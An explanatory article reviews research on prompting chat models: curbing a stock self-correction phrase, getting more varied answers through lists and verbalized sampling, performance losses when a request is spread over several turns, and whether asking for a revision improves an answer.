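Before and after the lesson, the students saw examples of a program's inputs and outputs, worked out what the program did, and wrote a prompt to get a model to write the program. The lesson taught them what information to include: a description of the input, the output and the steps between them, followed by an example. It didn't teach any special phrasing.

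Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the prompting group and 1.1 in the comparison group. After adjustment, the lesson was estimated to raise scores by about 0.76 of a problem out of eight. The 95% confidence interval was −0.02 to 1.53, so the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Some of the gain may have come from familiarity, because only the prompting group practised this type of problem during the lesson.

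Confidence grew much more than skill. It rose by 35.4 points in the prompting group and by 21.9 points in the other group, which had no prompting lesson and barely improved on the test. Feeling better at prompting is therefore poor evidence of getting better results.

### Can an instruction remove a stock phrase?

Chatbots are known for sentences that reject one description and replace it with a grander one, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." This is a form of epanorthosis, or self-correction, which Roman orators used deliberately. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) measured how often three sizes of Claude used it and tested ways to reduce it. Boggia is a teacher and trainer with a degree in humanities computing, according to Dolan (2026) in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*.

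In English, the overuse depended on the type of text. In speeches, the models used the device 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Journalism, encyclopedia articles and argumentative essays showed no clear difference. The speech and question results were only just significant, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

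A study by Druck and colleagues, described in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), found a much larger gap. It compared 10,000 web articles by people with 90,000 by nine models, and GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as people did. But it counted a wider range of phrases, including "rather than" and "does not", so its figure isn't directly comparable with Boggia's.

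Boggia tested a remedy by having the models write 72 short texts in Italian. Half the prompts had an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the Italian equivalents of "It is not X. It is Y" and "not X but Y". The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

| Type of text | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
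| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

The reductions for speeches and essays were statistically significant, but the one for promotional texts could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

Boggia says that the instruction brought the models' average back to roughly the human rate, about 14 for Italian speeches and 12 for essays. But it was too strong for the two larger models, which stopped using the device altogether, and too weak for the smallest, which only halved its use. Removing every such sentence could also remove corrections that a writer needs, for example to clear up a common misunderstanding.

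Two other methods lowered the average rate in a smaller test with no significance figures. Generating six versions and keeping the one with the fewest uses cut the rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Having the model rewrite its draft in affirmative language cut it to zero.

Even people find the device hard to count, and two readers who labelled the same passages agreed only moderately. Boggia's Italian detection program found about half of the genuine cases, and fewer than half of the passages it flagged were genuine. It was far more accurate on text from models than on text by people, where it mostly flagged ordinary contrasts. The rates measured for people may therefore be too high, in which case models overuse the device more than the figures show. The program counted only this family of phrases, so it couldn't detect whether another stock phrase had replaced them.

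## Can prompting make a model's answers more varied?

Asking for several answers in one message produces much more variety than sending the same request several times. Also asking for a probability with each answer, called verbalized sampling, added a little more variety in its inventors' experiments but not consistently in an independent experiment. Asking for originality also helps by some measures. Changing how the software draws words from the model seems to help less.

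### Four ways to get five coffee jokes

A user who wants five jokes about coffee could:

- open five new chats and ask for one joke in each
- ask for five jokes in one message
- ask for one joke, then write "tell another" four times
- ask for five jokes with a probability for each.

Asking for a joke in five separate chats may produce the same joke five times. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, all five chats return "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" Switching models may not help either. In a post about verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all giving the same joke.

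A model with mode collapse gives the most likely answer to whatever request it receives. When asked for one joke, it tells the most likely one, but when asked for five, it gives a list, which normally contains five different jokes. "Tell another" works similarly, because the earlier jokes are now part of the model's input, and repeating one would be an unlikely continuation.

Suppose a base model knows three coffee jokes and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while the chat model made from it always tells the first. These are the chances of ending up with each joke:

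| Method | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one joke | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for three and pick one at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ask for three with probabilities and draw one accordingly | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In theory, verbalized sampling can restore the base model's proportions, which a plain list can't do. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a model that lists every possible answer and states the base model's probabilities correctly. If each stated probability is off by up to two percentage points, so is the chance of getting that answer.

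The restored proportions matter only to someone who draws one answer at random, such as a developer generating test data. A person who reads the whole list sees all three jokes whatever their proportions.

### How much variety does each method add?

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ten models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. Each model continued poems, wrote stories and told jokes, with 100 prompts per task and 30 answers per prompt. With the list methods, each model was asked for five answers at a time. The diversity score is 1 minus the average embedding similarity between answers, as a percentage.

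| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, new chats | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Tell another" | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of repeating the request, but asking for a plain list achieved most of that gain: 89% for jokes, 66% for poems and 59% for stories. Asking the model to "tell another" did nearly as well as a list for jokes but achieved only about a third of the gain for poems and stories.

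These scores give every answer equal weight, whatever its stated probability, so the proof about proportions can't explain why verbalized sampling beat a plain list. Perhaps mentioning probabilities leads a model to include less obvious answers.

People also rated how dissimilar two texts were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average for poems rose from 1.90 with repeated requests to 2.39 with verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, but the scores measure only variety, not how much people liked the poems. The increase was about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes, though a plain list of jokes scored 2.93, almost the same as the 3.01 for verbalized sampling.

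Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average quality scores for verbalized sampling were one to three points out of 100 lower than its scores for repeated requests, but the effect differed widely between models. Scores for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, while those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7. Longer lists tended to bring more variety and lower quality, so asking for 20 options may not be better than asking for five.

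Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more, but their detailed results don't show this consistently. With the standard method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems gained more variety than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but GPT-4.1's gained less than GPT-4.1 mini's. For stories and jokes, both larger models gained slightly less than the smaller ones. The larger models did gain much more on poems when the prompt also told them to think step by step before listing their answers.

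Asking for several answers didn't make models less accurate. On 300 factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a plain request.

An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for a full list, or worse. On a set of simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers when a plain prompt asked for all of them, up to 50. The original verbalized sampling prompt, placed in the system prompt, covered 68.6%. A plain list request in the system prompt covered 68.1%, so the instruction's placement seems to have mattered more than asking for probabilities. An ordinary user probably loses little by leaving the probabilities out.

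### What do the stated probabilities mean?

The model writes these probabilities as text, and they don't necessarily match its real chances of giving each answer. In the coffee example, the five listed jokes have stated probabilities between 0.07 and 0.18, and the police report joke isn't among them, even though the model gave it every time in response to the plain request.

Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether the probabilities a model states resemble frequencies in the text that models learn from. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with a probability for each, then compared these with how often each state appears in about 900 million web documents, used as a stand-in for the companies' secret training data. The table gives the KL divergence from the web frequencies, where 0 would be a perfect match.

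| Method | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | 0.542 | 0.759 |
| Plain list of all states | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| List with probabilities | 0.139 | 0.150 |

The two plain lists score the same because a full list names each of the 50 states once, whichever model writes it. The stated probabilities come much closer to the web frequencies, but how often people mention a state is unusually easy to estimate. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), their comparison also covers countries and programming languages. Nobody can count how often a joke that a model has just made up appears on the web, so these results are little help in judging the 0.12 next to a joke.

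*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares the probabilities a model states with the choices it makes when asked repeatedly, using 300 airports as possible travel destinations. The two were very different at both a low and a normal temperature. Repeated requests mostly returned the model's top choice, while a single request for probabilities produced a broad spread.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) asked models to predict how groups of people would behave, and found that the distributions they stated tended to be more accurate than the ones they produced by answering repeatedly as individuals. A model's stated probability may therefore be a reasonable estimate of how common an answer is among people, even when it poorly predicts what the model will say next.

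Users can also ask for answers whose probability is below a set limit. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, lower limits generally increased variety. On questions with a fixed set of answers, though, the benefit for GPT-4.1 peaked at a limit of about 10%, and limits below 1% often produced no answers.

### Asking for originality

A user who wants one answer can ask for an unusual one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of doing this with their 12 metaphor topics and 15 models, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose the wordings in advance and collected 50 answers from each model for every combination. The prompts:

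- added the word "creative"
- asked for something original and memorable, without clichés
- asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- gave the model the role of a poet known for startling imagery
- told it to work out what most models would write, then do something else.

All five increased variety, both within each model and across the combined answers. The poet role worked best, raising the average dissimilarity between answers in the combined set by 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443. Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers don't explain the gains, because the poet's answers were about 26% shorter than the defaults.

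Each model's answers became more varied, but the models did not become much more different from each other. The average dissimilarity between different models' typical answers stayed roughly the same, and with the poet role it fell for 11 of the 12 topics. Effective rank between models did rise modestly.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the new answers contained new ideas or only new wording. Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in samples of the default answers and of the answers from two of the prompts, the poet role and the instruction to avoid what other models would write. The most common idea's share of the answers it could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

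This check may have missed some of the new ideas. An idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers shared it, and the share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers could be the one-off metaphors a user would hope for, and others could be muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so their results can't distinguish the two. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that most evaluations measure either variety or quality, but not both.

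### Does changing the sampling work as well?

Prompts change the probabilities that the model computes, whereas sampling settings change only how the software picks tokens from them. Min-p sampling, for example, is designed to keep text coherent at high temperatures by discarding tokens whose probability is too far below that of the most likely token.

In the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling slightly reduced extreme repetition, but most answers were still alike, with 81% of pairs scoring above 0.7 in similarity. They concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

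Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, proves little about other remedies, especially if min-p never increased variety. Some of them had previously re-examined the human evaluations in the original min-p paper and found that it left out a third of the scores. In the full data, they found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them.

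Raising the temperature has a clearer effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 1.4, poems generally became more varied but worse, whichever prompt they used. Verbalized sampling still gave a better balance of variety and quality at each temperature, so the two methods can work together. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers stayed alike even at high temperatures. They attribute part of the problem to the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, which restrict what the model writes.

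For most users the choice is simple, because several flagship models no longer offer a temperature setting, while anyone can change a prompt.

### Can a prompt repair what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 after each training stage and argue that the variety lost in training can't be restored just by changing how people use the finished model. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that prompting increases measured variety. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they address different questions.

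Karouzos's team gave every version of a model the same prompts, while Schaeffer's team changed the request and compared the results with the same models' default answers. Schaeffer's team had no base models for comparison, so they could not measure how much variety was missing. A training stage can permanently narrow a model's answers to one prompt even though other prompts can still produce different ones.

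Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing both questions together. In their test of Tülu 3 70B, the diversity score with a plain request fell from 22.5 for the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 15, or 66.8% of the base model's score. The trained model could still produce much of the variety, at least in this one family.

Some of the missing third may be mistakes, like the broken programs in Karouzos and colleagues' tests, so losing it isn't necessarily bad for users. The model may also have given different answers from the base model, so a score of 15 doesn't mean it recovered two-thirds of the base model's answers.

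Prompting can work around much of the narrowing, but it doesn't change how models answer plain requests, and Jiang and colleagues wanted a solution that requires nothing from users. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies could add the instructions in the system prompt or by rewriting users' requests. *PRISM* (2026) combines the two approaches by training models to produce variety on demand.

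### Who benefits from a list?

Asking for a list can also produce a stock answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state 100 times, it answered California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it gave 100 answers in five lists of 20. California came up five times, and the answers covered 20 states, so the model appears to have given essentially the same 20 states each time. If many users get the same list and take the first item, their final choices will be no more varied than before.

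A list of answers is useful to someone who wants to compare options, such as a writer looking for a metaphor or a couple choosing a name. But someone who needs one message cancelling dinner has to read five drafts, which might all lack the right reason.

More varied answers can fit a group better without fitting individuals much better, as another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows. They had models play people deciding how much of a $2 payment to give to charity, using descriptions of real participants. At each turn, the model wrote several replies and the software picked one. This brought the spread of donations much closer to the real one, with the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions falling from 0.39 to 0.20 on average. But the average error in predicting a particular person's donation barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.63.

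## What happens when a request is spread over several turns?

Chat models usually do worse when a user gives the details of a request over several messages instead of all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a large drop in all 15 models tested. Some newer models handle late details well on some tasks, but they have more trouble when the user switches tasks or considers a change and then rejects it. The best-supported remedy is to start a new chat with everything in one prompt.

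### One request in several pieces

Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each one into pieces. The requests covered six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one detail.

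GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. Nobody told the models under test that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. The team simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

To check whether splitting a request loses information or makes it harder to understand, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Models scored 95.1% as high on the list as on the original request, but only 61% as high when the same pieces arrived one at a time.

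That 39% is an average of the relative losses for each model on each task. It is the figure to use because the paper's two other figures, 35% in a chart caption and a fall from 90% to 65% in the introduction, don't match its detailed results. Averaging the published scores over all models and tasks gives a fall from about 67 to 40 out of 100. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the fall is from 84 to 49.

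GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested with different numbers of pieces, did worse even when a request was split into only two. But neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones much, whereas a new condition can change an entire program or calculation.

### Three hours or five?

One of the mathematics problems is about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs. When the problem is split across several messages, the first is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he is going to fight his sister, that he can make 20 snowballs an hour and that he wants 60. A model that answers at this point will divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours.

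The last message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour:

$$\frac{60}{20-8} = 5 \text{ hours}$$

To get this right, the model has to redo the division with a new rate. A model that builds on its earlier answer could easily go wrong. It might treat the melting as a side remark and repeat 3 hours, or it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. That is still too short, because more snowballs melt while Jay makes the replacements.

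Laban and colleagues think this kind of mistake is a major cause of the drop. Models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers. They also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of a conversation, and their long replies mixed assumptions with the user's facts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their replies were about a third longer.

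A model's early answers don't seem to be the main cause of the lost performance, because erasing them raises scores only slightly. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged." Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100.

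The average gain is small, but some effects are larger. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. This figure overstates the effect of editing, because each conversation got about six attempts and a failed conversation sometimes succeeds when rerun unchanged. But when the researchers also reran one model's conversations without edits, editing still helped more than rerunning. An early answer like "3 hours" can therefore ruin a conversation, but such answers don't explain most of the loss. Erasing replies also removes any useful work they contained, which may be another reason the average gain is small.

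### Less able or less reliable?

Laban and colleagues ran every request ten times in each format to separate a model's best performance from its consistency. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on a request, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. When requests arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same request averaged about 50 points.

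These measures are crude for tasks with right or wrong answers. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from ten conversations in ten to six, it still gets the highest possible score for aptitude but the lowest for reliability. Even so, the result shows that models could often still solve the problem, so a user who gets a bad answer has a fair chance of getting a better one by trying again.

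Setting the temperature to 0, which removes randomness from the sampling, helped much less when a request came in pieces than when it came all at once. GPT-4o's unreliability at this setting was about 30 points for requests in pieces, compared with 2.8 for complete ones. Models aren't perfectly deterministic even at a temperature of 0, and a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

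### Does the model misinterpret the user?

The simulated user never tells the model that an answer is wrong. If the model answers "3 hours", the user only mentions that some snowballs melt. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can take such a message as approval of the previous answer when the user means it as a correction. They consider the early guess reasonable, because training rewards helpful answers and a short request leaves the model to guess what a typical user wants.

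Their remedy is a second model, called a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer isn't satisfied with it.

GPT-5.2 averaged 91 with complete requests, 48.5 with requests in pieces and 72.6 with the mediator. (The paper reports 92.7 for complete requests, but the four task scores average 91.) GPT-4o mini and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 also regained about three-fifths of the points they had lost.

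The mediator clearly helps, but this doesn't prove that it helps by better understanding what the user meant. It also has a rule to collect facts only from the user and ignore the model's replies, so the improvement could come from discarding bad answers or from bringing scattered facts together. Bringing the facts together probably matters more, since Li and colleagues gained little by erasing replies.

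Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last message the user has supplied everything, and models do well when they get the same pieces as a list. As further evidence, they say that performance falls by a constant 60% or so in models of every size. In the results they rely on, models actually kept about 60% of their performance, with a range of 51% to 66%.

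### When the user changes the request

Real users also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations that include these changes. Each conversation ends with a request from an existing test, so the test's own checker can mark the final answer. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table.

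The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent. Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation.

| Change during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Research by searching | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one complete message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| User adds details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| User corrects details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| User switches task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
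| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower in mathematics when details were added late. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on problems from the same source. Newer models may well have improved, but the GPT-5.5 test was also easier, because it held back only two details and the user introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Late details still lowered scores by 19 points in research.

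Small differences in the table mean little, since there were only 100 database and research questions and 50 software problems. The apparent benefit of correcting details in software repair may be due to chance. The drop in mathematics after a task switch is more convincing, because it comes from 200 problems and appears in other models too.

Part of the difficulty is working out what the user now wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the current request in mathematics conversations, it was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, but 82% after the user had switched tasks twice.

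Models also differed widely. With all three kinds of change, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for software repair fell only from 86 to 84, while GPT-5.1's fell from 72 to zero. GPT-5.1 scored zero partly because it often used up the test's limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files.

A user can also consider a change and decide against it, which should leave the answer as it was. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 tasks and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In one example, a customer buying four bags for a total of $300 asks about buying two instead. The correct total stays at $300 if they reject the idea and becomes $150 if they accept it.

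The researchers ran matching versions in a single message, to separate the effect of the change from the effect of spreading the request out. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Version | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| User asks two clarifying questions | Not tested | 51.0 |
| User proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| User proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2 | 47.4 |

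The changed tasks weren't much harder in themselves, since models scored 90.9% when a single message stated the new version directly. But mentioning and rejecting an idea within one message still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. In conversations, about 60% of the new errors after a rejection included the rejected content. Someone who thinks aloud in a prompt may therefore get a better answer by deleting the abandoned ideas before sending it.

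The largest drop in the table, 36 points, comes just from spreading the original request over several messages. The drop varied greatly by task. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% in coding, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Something about the database test may have limited all the models, because five of the eight, ranging from a fairly small open model to GPT-5.6 Luna, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. In Tack and colleagues' database test, GPT-5.5 lost just four points when the user added details late.

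### When the model has to look things up

Many chatbots search documents before they answer, so a conversation can also go wrong when a vague message makes a poor search query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions that require combining several facts. Answers were scored by how closely their words matched the correct answer.

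Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. These losses are much smaller than the original 39%, though the tasks and scoring also differ.

Splitting a question up changed its wording. When the search used all the messages, this rewording seems to have caused the whole average loss. Putting the reworded pieces into one message lowered scores by about 5.8 points out of 100, and spreading them over several turns then raised scores by about 0.6 points. Searching again after each message sometimes found documents that a single search had missed. The scoring also favoured conversations, because it counted the best answer a model gave at any point.

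The effect depended on the search method. A simple keyword search lost 11.7 points from the rewording and regained 5.2 over the conversation. HippoRAG, which first picks out the names in a question, lost only 1.4 points from the rewording but another 3.4 from the conversation.

One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B beat it by 5.1 points on complete questions but only about matched it in conversations, so you can't choose the best model for a long chat from a benchmark of single questions. But even Gemma's results became less predictable, with its unreliability nearly doubling.

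### Restating, restarting and retraining

A user can't always know every detail in advance, so several teams have looked for ways to repair a conversation after the details arrive. One way to compare their results is to calculate how much of the lost performance each remedy recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with remedy} - \text{score in pieces}}{\text{score with whole request} - \text{score in pieces}}$$

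| Remedy | Model | Whole request | In pieces | With remedy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all earlier details in every message | GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 18% |
| Restate everything in a final message | GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 52% |
| Have a mediator rewrite the conversation | GPT-5.2 | 91 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| Restate the current request at every turn, after task switches | GPT-5.5 | 80 | 65 | 75 | 67% |
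| Retrain the model | Phi-4 | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The rows come from different experiments, except for the two GPT-4o rows, which come from the same one, so small differences between rows from different experiments don't matter. Restating everything at the end worked better than repeating it throughout, but users often don't know which message will be the last.

GPT-4o scored 76.6 when a full list of details came at the end of a conversation and 90.9 when a similar list opened a new one. The old conversation therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, even though the user had restated everything. This supports the advice from Laban and colleagues to start a new chat with a single complete prompt.

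They suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into the new chat. The summary is worth checking first, because the lists in the experiment were complete by design, whereas a model's own summary might omit a detail or include one of its guesses. When Liu and colleagues had conversations summarised without the mediator's rules, GPT-4o mini's average score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7.

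Search systems are a partial exception to the advice to restart. Handa and Azad found that repeating or consolidating details within the conversation fully restored performance for search methods that begin by picking out names or keywords, but only partly restored it for other methods.

Developers could reduce the need for these workarounds through training. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems split into pieces. They first fine-tuned each model to hold back its answer and ask for missing details. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 55.6, but models trained this way tended to hold back too often.

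The next stage trained the model to match its original version. The original model received all the pieces in one message and wrote an answer. The model in training received the same pieces over a conversation, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the original model's. Llama's score rose to 71.7, about the same as the 71.5 it originally scored with all the pieces in one message. The five models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance.

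This is good evidence that the models already had the necessary ability, because no stronger model supplied any final answers. But the smallest model's score on single-message lists fell from 60.2 to 52.6. Chen, Wu and Leskovec also tried four remedies that need no training, such as telling the model in the system prompt to wait for all the details. These helped only slightly or made performance worse.

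Training models to ignore rejected ideas is harder. Chen and colleagues used a similar method that gave the teacher only the requirements still in effect. Average accuracy in four open models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, but in conversations with a rejected change it reached only 38.6%.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

Laban and colleagues checked a sample of their simulated conversations by hand and judged that the software had worked as intended in about 98% of them. But unlike real users, the simulated user always states its aim at the start, supplies every necessary detail by the end, and never loses patience or changes the subject. For these reasons, they think the experiment probably underestimates how often models get lost in practice.

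It could also overestimate the problem. A real person who sees "3 hours" might reply "No, you forgot that some of them melt", which is much clearer than mentioning the melting without commenting on the answer. People may also give several details at once.

The tasks were also limited, since most had a correct answer and none was creative. A user who asks for a wedding speech and then adds the couple's names, a funny story and a time limit might have the same trouble, but these experiments didn't test that.

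Real questions can get harder as a conversation goes on. Simulations that split one fixed task across several turns don't capture this. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on patients' questions from 238 Reddit conversations with medical professionals. GPT-4o compared their answers with the professionals' replies. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions but 59.0 on their third, and the other four models' scores also fell.

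To test whether the models' own earlier answers had made their later ones worse, the researchers replaced those earlier answers with the professionals' replies. GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions were simply harder. But the patients had written those questions in response to a professional, and might have asked something different after reading a chatbot's answer.

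## Does asking for a revision improve an answer?

Asking for a revision usually helps if the user says what is wrong, because chat models are much better at fixing faults that someone points out than at finding faults themselves. Telling them only to try again often works no better than generating a fresh answer. A revision can also damage parts that were already good. When models revise prose, they tend to move the writer's text towards their own style.

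### What does each request tell the model?

Suppose a model has written a wedding speech that is too long and gets the name of the groom's sister wrong. The user could respond in several ways:

| Request | What the model learns | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Make it better" | The user wants changes | What is wrong, if anything, and what would count as better |
| "That's not right, try again" | The speech failed | What is wrong |
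| "His sister is called Ana, and it has to be under three minutes" | Both faults | How to fix them without spoiling the rest |

Pressing the regenerate button tells the model nothing. It only draws another answer to the same request.

### Can a model find its own faults?

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that models could improve their work on a range of tasks by criticising and rewriting it. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

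*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay makes a particular point. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item. This standard is strict, because a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten items would pass only about 35% of the time.

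Each model wrote an answer and then had four chances to revise it. In one version of the test, it received no hint about what to change. In the other, the researchers told it which checklist items it had missed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Revised without hints | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
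| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Gemini scored highest without feedback, at 31.3%. With feedback, 11 of the 34 models scored above 90%. Lee and colleagues say that large open models can also reach near-perfect scores, but DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model above 90%, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 64.9%.

The feedback came from the same checklist that decided the score, so the last column mainly measures how well models follow specific instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro could find and fix many of its faults once it knew the criteria, which helps explain the low scores without hints. When given the whole checklist but not its results, it reached 75.8%, gaining about 70% of the benefit of full feedback.

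Like a short first request, "Make it better" doesn't tell the model what the user considers good. Stating the criteria should help even if the user hasn't worked out which ones the draft fails. But the list needs to be complete. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half the criteria, models corrected their answers on those but struggled with the rest.

Results without hints also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and little in mathematics, while GPT-5 did the opposite.

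### Is it the feedback or the extra attempt?

All these models are now old. Tests of 2026 models mostly tell the model at least that its answer failed, which makes them tests of "try again" rather than "make it better". They also have to deal with luck. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

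A model can therefore appear to learn from a conversation when it has only had more attempts.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using 13 open models. One model, the student, attempted a problem, and a program checked the answer. If it was wrong, a second model, the teacher, explained what was wrong without giving the solution. The student had up to ten attempts. Every model took both roles, and the problems came from four areas that allow automatic checking.

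For comparison, students also retried with no feedback or wrote feedback for themselves. The table shows how many percentage points the students gained between their first and tenth attempts.

| Task | Retrying alone | Own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
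| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half of the gain that student models made with feedback from their best teacher model. When students wrote their own feedback, they gained only a few more points. Feedback from the best teacher added 10 to 17 points over retrying alone, though these figures slightly overstate the benefit because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

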